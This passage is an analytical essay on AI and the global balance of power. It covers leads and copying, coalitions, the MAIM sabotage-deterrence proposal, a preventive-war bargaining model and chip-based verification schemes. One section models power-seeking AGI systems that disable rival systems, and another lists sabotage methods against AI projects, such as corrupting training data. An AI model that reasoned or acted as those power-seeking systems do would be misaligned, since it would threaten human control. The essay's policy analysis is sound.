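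The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once confused these two ways of measuring a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one actor could come to dominate even if AI progress was gradual. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for domination since the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of four months to three years would be enough if progress became 10 to 100 times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work that everyone can use, its lead in time shrinks sharply as the whole field speeds up.

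Capability also may not feed back into growth as strongly as x² implies. If growth rises only with the square root of capability, the same 2-to-1 lead falls to about 1.46 to 1 by t = 2. AI shows some signs of diminishing returns, since developers have had to multiply their computing power to get steady improvements. Training a new model can take months, and building a power station takes longer. The leader's advantage depends on how many times it can double its capability before its rival reaches the leader's starting point. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of three months, it doubles twice, a factor of 4. With a doubling time of three weeks, it doubles more than eight times, a factor of over 256.

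### When copying holds a lead down

The equation leaves out the spread of know-how. Suppose that the follower, whose capability is y, can also copy from the leader:

dy/dt = y² + m(x − y)

Here m is the speed of copying, so a follower with a larger m closes more of the gap in a given time. The ratio x/y falls when m is greater than y, the growth rate the follower would have without copying, and rises when m is smaller.

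With m fixed at 3, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.55 by t = 0.3. It then starts to rise, because the follower's own growth has become faster than its copying. At t = 0.4 the ratio is about 1.7, compared with 6 without copying, but by t = 0.45 it is back above 2. Copying at a constant speed therefore delays the leader's escape but doesn't prevent it. If copying gets faster as the leader gets more capable, so that m = cx, the ratio settles at 1/c. With c = 0.25, the leader never becomes more than four times as capable as the follower.

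In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how quickly countries could copy new technology. Kokotajlo thought copying would stay slow because engineers who take apart a new product would work at human speed, even if the research behind it ran 100 times faster, and because a foreign government couldn't place a human spy in a company staffed entirely by AI. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that people copying a machine start with more clues than its inventors had.

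They came closer to agreement once they specified how far behind the copiers were. Davidson estimated that a six-month lead during a very rapid burst of AI progress might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. He accepted that copying could then be too slow. But he thought followers might have time to catch up if AI progress levelled off while the robot economy still had years of growth ahead. So copying works best when followers already have AI nearly as good as the leader's, because it can stop a small lead from growing but may do little to reduce a large one.

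A leading country's own companies could also spread its technology. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with factories, materials and workers, and no single country has most of these. In Forethought's example, American AI systems show workers in German factories how to build advanced robots, which leaves the robots, and the machines that make more of them, in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Forethought doubts that the United States is united enough to do so now, but thinks a small group that had taken power in a coup might be, because AI systems could run the government and economy for it. A coup could therefore remove a check in the horizontal balance as well as in the vertical one.

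### From a lead to domination

Trade also limits one country's ability to outgrow the rest. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without their cooperation. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Britain's share grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

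Even a country with 70 percent would still depend on others for some essential goods. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories need and no other country could quickly replace. Davidson thought such a supplier could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the leader's rival. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to overcome this dependence by stealing ASML's data, buying the company or hiring away its staff.

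A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. In Forethought's example, the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, though Davidson later thought faster growth more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. The company's government would also have nine months to notice and intervene.

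Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. But it would have to claim far more than its share before the others could stop it, and nobody knows whether a head start would be enough to do that.

An actor can also be far richer than its rivals without being able to disarm them. A country with 90 percent of the world's output could still lose its largest cities to a few surviving missiles. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its analysis, although a country that saw itself being outgrown would have a strong reason to attack early. To dominate its rivals, the leader therefore needs a way to stop retaliation, and has to find and use it before they catch up or strike.

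### Why a leader might hold back

In the grab model, an actor that is certain to win will seize power if it values total power more than its present share. Few real leaders could be certain, and those who aren't may prefer a safe share to a gamble. Suppose two powers each hold half of a world worth 100, and one has a 70 percent chance of conquering the other but loses everything if it fails. Attacking would leave it with 70 on average, against 50 for peace. But people usually value the first half of a fortune more than the second. If a leader's satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, peace yields about 7.07 and attacking yields 7.00 on average, so the leader would choose peace. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. But that monopoly fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage, so the example is better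 evidence that uncertain leaders are cautious than that a leader sure of winning would hold back.

Defence may also require fewer resources than attack. A defender can patch its software, disperse its forces and keep offline copies of its AI models, and the attacker has to overcome all of this at once. The advantage may not last, and it can differ between cyberspace, biology and nuclear weapons. An attacker needs only one field where attack is easy, if success there would disable the victim.

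Rivals can also combine. Suppose a leader has a capability of 4 and three rivals have 2 each. The leader can beat any one of them but has less than the three together. If the rivals pool their economies and grow as a single actor under the x² equation, they start at 6 and outgrow the leader. If they stay separate, the leader equals all three combined at t = 0.125 and has twice their total by t = 0.2. A coalition therefore has to form early, when the leader still looks like an ordinary competitor and joining seems to require giving up a lot. The leader can also pay one rival to stay out.

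A winning coalition can itself split, with a majority excluding the rest. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to oppose the first exclusion, even from the winning side. Forethought finds two replies to this argument especially strong. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. The risk of later exclusion is therefore a better safeguard in a world of many similar actors than in one with a large, united state.

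### Attack, defence and delay

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest formally in *The Polarity Problem*. Their actors are AGI systems that seek power on their own account, not states. An attack permanently disables any system without a finished defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. Let AT be the time it takes to prepare an attack, DT the time it takes to prepare a defence, and LT the time by which the second system lags behind the first. The first system wins outright if

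AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three, the leader needs a lead of more than three days to attack before its rival's defence is ready. If the attack takes 30 days instead, the leader needs more than 27. The time it takes a new system to become capable of attack or defence makes no difference, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both.

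Nobody knows these times, so the paper uses probabilities. With average times of 60 for the lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, and modest uncertainty about each, a single winner is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. Another example, with a lag of months and preparation times of days, gives at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner. These figures show how much the result depends on the inputs and are not forecasts.

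In a more realistic version, a system attacks only if it expects to gain from it. As in the grab model, this depends on its chance of winning and how much it would lose by failing. If it would lose nothing, any chance of winning is enough. Attack becomes less attractive when a system is unsure who is ahead. A system that gives itself even odds of being six months ahead or six months behind has good reason to defend itself first. Having more rivals also makes attack less attractive. An attacker with an independent 80 percent chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 41 percent chance of beating them all.

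Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making a failed attack worse for the attacker and keeping rivals unsure of one another's position. The second recommendation depends on their assumption that the systems can't bargain. When rivals can make deals, knowing who would win often helps prevent a war, because the weaker side can concede something in advance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the systems can't bargain because of the commitment problem, in which the stronger system could accept a concession and attack later. But if rivals could verify agreements and make them binding, secrecy might make both sides less safe.

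The model also assumes that the defender starts late, which favours the attacker. Governments and companies could prepare defences before any dangerous system existed. If this gave the defender a ten-day head start, the condition in the first example would become 6 < LT + 3 − 10, and the leader would need a lead of more than 13 days instead of more than three.

### A forecast that rests on four guesses

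A forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, attempts an overall forecast. It defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no nation holds a decisive strategic advantage until at least the end of the century. A unipolar outcome is one in which a nation gets the advantage and uses it to control the future. The forecast comes from a short calculation:

| Aim of the leading project | Chance that it tries | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Product |
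|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, about 17 percent |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25 percent |

The remaining 58 percent is existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future. According to the post, attempts at domination would likely be more dangerous because a rushed project would neglect safety and its rivals might start a war.

All four inputs are one person's judgement, not based on data or a model, and small changes to them have large effects on the results. If the leading project were twice as likely to aim for a multipolar outcome as a unipolar one, the results would be about 8 percent unipolar, 50 percent multipolar and 42 percent catastrophe.

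The calculation also assumes that a project either achieves its aim or ends in catastrophe. Yet in one of the post's scenarios, a state secretly pursues domination, other nuclear powers discover it, and their threats force it into a joint project. The table omits this case, in which an attempt at a unipolar outcome leads to a multipolar one. If such failures are common, the multipolar share should be higher. The calculation is more useful as a reminder that there are possibilities besides one power winning and several powers surviving.

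### Cases between one power and many

In another of the post's multipolar scenarios, a single superintelligence serves all the nuclear states. The four tests from the first section can help determine whether that is a balance, because counting the powers is not enough.

A singleton might forbid conquest and dangerous weapons and otherwise let communities live as they like. It would still dominate them, because nothing would stop it from adding more rules. The communities would exist only with its permission, so they would not be independent. People might be able to influence their own town or country and peacefully correct its mistakes, but they could do neither with the singleton. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists further dangers of putting all power in one place: it attracts ruthless people, a single accident can ruin everything, and rivals who see it coming may attack first. The same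 post acknowledges that a world of many powers has dangers too, including the spread of biological weapons. The main attraction of a tolerant singleton is that it might handle those dangers better.

A world government with divided votes is harder to classify as either coexistence or victory by one power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one could arise without anybody planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whom it obeys. If that system quickly leads to superintelligence, the project's governing board may find itself able to control the world. Forethought argues that this possibility is a reason to prefer that the first project belong to a coalition of democratic governments rather than to a company or a single state, but stresses that other considerations could outweigh it.

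The coalition's member states would have fixed, weighted votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

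Suppose three members of a coalition hold 45, 35 and 20 percent of the votes. No member can dominate the others by voting, but any two can outvote the third, and the whole coalition can dominate everyone outside it. The members remain independent only if each can enforce its vote, for example by controlling part of the access to the AI system. Otherwise, whoever controls the system can ignore the result. Citizens of member countries would have influence through their own elections, but other people would have little. The renegotiation date is the plan's best provision for peaceful correction, but nobody outside the coalition could make the members honour it.

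In a stalemate held by fear, several powers could destroy one another and none could disarm the rest. This passes the test of domination, and the powers persist as long as fear deters them from attacking. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects could support such a stalemate before anyone has the weapons for it. As with the three automated states in the first section, the stalemate would not by itself give ordinary people any influence. Fear may even hurt them, since a government that expects an attack can use that threat to justify secrecy and treating critics as traitors. Democracies could still change their governments peacefully, but the rivals would struggle to correct the stalemate itself because none could safely disarm first. Of the three cases, this stalemate comes closest to today's horizontal balance.

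### Russell's forecast

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that a stalemate of this kind could not last. In *The Future of Mankind*, an essay that UnHerd dates to 1950, he predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophe, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. None of the three had happened by 2000. The United States was then much stronger than any other country, but it could not safely have disarmed Russia, which still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

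Russell's failed prediction is evidence against the idea that a dangerous rivalry must soon end in ruin or unification. A state can prefer a frightening peace to a war it expects to lose or barely survive, and it can keep making that choice year after year. Anyone who argues that one power must win has to explain how one side could win, as well as why competition is unstable.

But fifty years of survival are weak evidence that the danger was small. With a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the world would have had a 60 percent chance of surviving fifty years. Even with a 2 percent risk, the chance would have been 36 percent, so survival would not have been very surprising. Also, if the worst outcome had happened, no one could look back on Russell's forecast.

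Technology also helped preserve the nuclear stalemate. Bombs became far more powerful after 1950, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a large missile attack, and in 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences. Neither had found a reliable defence by 2000, but AI research might produce one.

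## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A country that expects a rival to outgrow or disarm it could try to wreck the rival's AI project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such attacks could keep any state from reaching superintelligence alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

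If a state builds a superintelligent system and controls it, that state may be able to dominate everyone else. If it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that foresees this has less reason to start one.

### What states would threaten

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as an escalation ladder:

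1. Espionage, such as reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, so that training produces a worse model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

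To use the ladder, each side must be able to see what the other is building, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. Each side must also be able to tell such a project from a data centre that only serves customers, and to hit something the project can't quickly replace.

Hendrycks and colleagues think these conditions already hold, which is why they call MAIM the default. A single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would let a rival spy on most AI companies. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Training runs also go wrong by accident, which gives a saboteur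 cover. On this view, deterrence requires a shared understanding of the situation but no treaty.

### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence and that governments should strengthen the deterrent this creates. The two claims need separate arguments, because someone could expect the sabotage and dread it, or think it would be useful but that no government will dare to attempt it.

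Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to tell one another what would provoke each step on the escalation ladder, and to get better at cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles. They also advise states to build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and open them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. They intend the standoff to buy time and don't expect it to last for decades.

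Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reconstructs the descriptive claim as three premises. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the logic would fit other pairs:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months.
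3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

The first premise is supported by the possibility that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one, and Chinese spies could probably follow its progress. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and even if they do, nuclear weapons might protect China. The second premise is supported by the fact that no American promise would bind the United States once it was dominant. But China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing American models. The third premise is supported by the American public, which probably cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and by China's ability to offer to slow down too. But Washington might think Beijing was bluffing.

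Delaney gives the premises probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, and multiplies them to get about a 25 percent chance that the threat works. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down, so the threat would lead to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it works. These are one person's judgements, but anyone who relies on MAIM needs to estimate both probabilities.

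Whether to strengthen MAIM also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one the United States dominates. Someone whose answers favour MAIM might leave data centres open enough for rivals to watch and attack, while someone whose answers favour an American race to superintelligence would harden them. Delaney expects both to support research on verification.

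### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that it is a mistake to judge MAIM by whether it meets the conditions for nuclear deterrence. Still, the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence affect how well MAIM could work.

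Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. So two governments could watch the same project and disagree about whether it was ahead.

Attackers are also harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney raise this objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could tell who was behind it. That may hold for a state that expects sabotage, but a company that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about a rival's determination, so a covert attack can delay its project without deterring it from continuing. A victim that notices the attack may also blame the wrong country.

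A saboteur has to act before the project is finished, so deterrence depends on how fast the project moves. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. A saboteur that fails to detect a recursion in time may be unable to stop it later, whereas a nuclear power can still retaliate after an attack it didn't see coming.

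The most fundamental difference is whether the loser can retaliate. In the grab model, an attacker that stood to lose its cities had to be about 93 percent sure of success for a first strike to be worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AGI race has no such safeguard, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field and the loser could not strike back.

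The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a superintelligent system would struggle to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if missile defences became perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which the weaker side can win if it is willing to run the greater risk.

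If Fearon is right, a country can survive losing the AI race, so it has much less reason to risk a war by sabotaging the winner. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders who fear a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike is impossible.

### Why a declining power may attack

Fearon explained the logic of such attacks in 1995, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. Both asked why two sides would fight when a deal would spare them the losses of war. One answer is the commitment problem, which a two-period model illustrates.

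In each period, a rising side and a declining side divide a prize worth 1. Both multiply the value of the second period by δ, a number below 1, because it comes later. The declining side either attacks or proposes a division, which the rising side can accept or answer with war. A war reduces each side's payoff by c once, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The rising side would win with probability p in the first period and p + Δ in the second, where Δ is the shift in power.

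The solution starts at the end. In the second period the rising side can expect p + Δ − c from a war, so it accepts any share at least that large. The declining side offers exactly that share and keeps

1 − p − Δ + c

In the first period the declining side can't keep more than the whole prize. The most it can get from peace over both periods is therefore

1 + δ(1 − p − Δ + c)

If it attacks at once, it wins with probability 1 − p and then holds the prize in both periods. An attack is worth

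(1 − p)(1 + δ) − c

The declining side attacks if this is more than the best peace can offer:

(1 − p)(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − p − Δ + c)

Multiplying out gives

1 + δ − p − δp − c > 1 + δ − δp − δΔ + δc

The terms 1, δ and −δp appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

−p − c > −δΔ + δc

and, after rearranging,

δΔ > p + c(1 + δ)

Suppose p = 0.2, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. The right side is then 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.39. The table compares a small shift in power with a large one. In both cases the rising side would accept a share of zero in the first period because its share will be larger in the second.

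| | Δ = 0.3 | Δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| δΔ, to compare with 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Declining side, from peace | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Declining side, from attacking | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Rising side, from peace | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Rising side, if attacked | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Result | Peace | Attack |

When Δ is 0.6, both sides would still do better than war under a deal that gives the declining side everything in the first period and half in the second. That deal is worth 1.45 to the declining side and 0.45 to the rising side. But in the second period the rising side can demand 0.7 instead of 0.5 by threatening war, and nothing will make it keep its promise. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it is still strong. This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other's strength.

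The attack becomes worthwhile when Δ passes about 0.43. A limit that kept Δ at 0.3 would leave both sides better off than a war would. The rising side, for example, would get 0.36 instead of 0.28. A threat meant to keep Δ small could therefore benefit both sides, provided the rising side can prove it is staying under the limit.

### What sabotage changes

Sabotage gives the declining side an alternative to war. Suppose sabotage subtracts 0.05 from that side's payoff but cuts the shift in power from 0.6 to 0.3. Its net payoff is then 1.49, compared with 1.42 from attacking and 1.27 from doing nothing. Sabotage can therefore replace war if it really is this effective and subtracts this little.

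The threat of sabotage may still fail to deter anyone from racing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having a rival destroy it. In the model, the rising side gets 0.36 if it holds back. If it races, it gets 0.36 if sabotaged and 0.63 if it escapes sabotage, minus the resources it used on the attempt in either case. With a 20 percent chance of escape, racing brings an average gain of 0.054 before subtracting those resources, so the rising side will race if the attempt uses less than that.

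Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state racing under threat has to spend heavily on protection as well as on the project itself, and that its refusal to negotiate gives rivals grounds for harsher measures. Together these could push the cost of the attempt above 0.054. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage would still be useful against a state that raced anyway, because it would slow the project and communicate alarm. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but if the threat has to be carried out repeatedly, it isn't working as a deterrent.

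Sabotage can reduce the risk of deliberate war, but it can also make unnecessary attacks more common when the attacker has little to lose. Suppose the declining side can't tell whether Δ will be 0.3 or 0.6. It should start a war only if it puts the chance of the larger shift above 44 percent. If it would lose only 0.05 by sabotage, it should sabotage when that chance is above 19 percent. It could therefore sabotage a project that was four times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

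### Whether rivals can see and stop a project

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that governments may watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are the easiest to track, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A country that stockpiled chips for a cloud service could appear to be racing to build superintelligence. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, often at several sites. Spies who watch them for warning signs could also steal secrets that speed up their own country's project.

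Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, and that MAIM would at least give states a reason to accept inspections. Their reply assumes that states would target one another's data centres even without a policy of sabotage. If they would not, the policy would add a new way for a misreading to start a conflict. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. A standoff that delayed superintelligence without bringing inspections would prolong that period.

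Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. Delaney notes that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give China an obvious moment to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion is such a line, and vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the country's power grid.

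But research is automated gradually, whereas a power grid either fails or keeps running. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers. A line at full automation may leave rivals little time once a state crosses it, but developers may already have crossed a line at partial automation.

A state could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Delaney replies that computing is still concentrated and that hardening it would take long enough for a rival to catch up. He adds that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the United States. This would work against hardened projects only by making the conflict far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer deterrence to a race but identify the same problem, since only the threat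 of missiles would remain if projects became resistant to hackers and covert sabotage.

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. Yet they also want developers to protect their models from terrorists, so security would have to stop a terrorist group while still letting in a foreign intelligence service. The gap in hacking skills between the two may be wide today, but it could narrow as AI makes small groups more capable.

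### Whether sabotage would stay limited

The United States and China are both nuclear powers, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. Taiwan increases the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

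Even a small risk of nuclear war can make sabotage a bad choice for the declining side. In the model, sabotage against a large shift gave that side a payoff 0.22 higher than doing nothing. If nuclear war would lower its payoff by 20, sabotage stops being worthwhile once the chance that it leads to nuclear war is above 1.1 percent. A government that puts the risk higher than that won't carry out the threat, and a rival that knows this won't be deterred.

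In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a September 2026 newspaper column, Kluth recalls how the strategist Thomas Schelling described threats of this kind. Two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would deliberately start a fire, but either can behave recklessly enough to make one more likely. Threats of sabotage between nuclear powers would work partly in the same way, because the target fears a conflict that gets out of hand. The clear escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would make accidents less likely, but would also reduce that fear.

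Other proposals try to reduce the shift in power without threatening attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces however fast AI progresses. In the model, better defences keep Δ small by making the declining side harder to beat later. Better defences cause less alarm than sabotage, but they may fail if the leader's capabilities grow faster than anyone can prepare for. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the leader may also have its own reason to cooperate, if each side believes that misuse or loss of control would hurt everyone.

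### What governments said in 2026

If MAIM were already restraining the United States, one might expect its government to avoid talk of winning everything. In September 2026, President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. In the model's terms, he was announcing a large Δ. The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) connects his remarks to a November 2025 executive order that compared the government's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such a project would invite sabotage.

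Such statements count against the claim that MAIM is the default, though not decisively. The public would not see successful covert sabotage, and the threat might not restrain states until a recursion seemed close. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely for now, but it also gives both sides little reason to hold back.

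### How MAIM does on the four tests

If the threats worked, MAIM would pass the test of preventing one state from dominating the others, because rivals would disable any project that might bring a decisive strategic advantage. Several powers would also persist, but only those able to detect and sabotage a project would have any say, and other countries would depend on their restraint.

The threat of sabotage would give ordinary people no influence over their own governments. China might sabotage an American superintelligence project to protect itself, but it would have no such reason to stop an American president from replacing soldiers with obedient robots, and the same is true in reverse. A government could also put down a revolt with AI far weaker than the kind that would alarm a foreign rival, so it could remove its people's leverage without provoking sabotage.

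The standoff would help peaceful correction in some ways and hinder it in others. It would delay superintelligence, leaving time to fix mistakes in how developers build it, and governments could negotiate new limits as they learned more. But officials would set those limits largely in secret, using intelligence that voters couldn't check. Voters could replace their own leaders but would have no say in when a foreign government attacked.

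## Verified limits and binding commitments between rivals

In the bargaining model from the previous section, limiting the rising side's gain in power could prevent both war and sabotage. But a promise to keep to that limit works only if the other side can check it and the rising side can't quietly break it.

Inspections have worked for missiles. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left a factory in Utah. Pairs of rivals usually prefer to do the inspecting themselves. In Uppsala University's data on past treaties (2026), two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, about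 ten times as often as two-party treaties, because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate.

An inspector can recognize a missile by its size and shape, but a rack of AI chips looks the same whatever it is computing. To find out what the chips are doing, the inspector would have to examine the software and data, which the owner most wants to hide. Two governments may reject a limit that both would like, because checking it would reveal too much.

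### Chips that report on their own use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building inspection into the hardware. Its device, called a flexHEG, puts an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, inside a sealed enclosure.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions that pass in either direction. It also holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign statements so that anyone can confirm which device they came from. Guarantee processors in thousands of devices can combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train. The claim doesn't reveal the exact number, the data or the design of the model.

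The enclosure protects the key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secrets on both chips, and the device can no longer sign anything. Manufacturers could also design the system to blow microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, because few countries would buy chips that a rival might destroy from afar.

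A flexHEG can also enforce rules. Its firmware, the software built into the guarantee processor, could block any training run above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests. *Part III* of the same series (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes agreements in which the chips only report from those in which they also block. If the chips only report, a state can break the limit at any time, but the others will see it and can respond. If they also block, no state can change the rules on its own.

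Each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this to two American encryption standards. Petrie and colleagues therefore want everyone to be able to inspect the design. If that isn't enough, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. A third country could then trust the device unless it thought the two blocs were colluding.

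The factories need watching too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

The chance that sampling finds at least one altered device is over 99 percent if 5,000 have been altered, but less than 10 percent if 100 have. Sampling is therefore good at preventing a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. It does little to stop the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie would add other obstacles, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that a cheat could not buy back the altered batch.

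### Who can change the rules

Rules for AI go out of date quickly, so somebody has to be able to update them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major states or blocs serve as approvers, and new rules take effect only if all of them sign. Each update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and a device without a current update stops working. This prevents a state from staying on old, looser rules after the others move to stricter ones.

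But expiry also lets each approver blackmail the rest. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign the next update and shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current rules during a disagreement, but it is hard to choose how many. If one signature is enough, an approver can publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two out of three are needed, any two approvers can blackmail the third. The approvers could keep their keys in devices that cannot sign two conflicting updates, but nobody has worked out the details.

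Voting instead of requiring unanimity would let a large majority restrain a single powerful state, which gives that state a good reason to insist on a veto. Smaller countries might share one approver's seat.

### Preserving the balance or protecting independence

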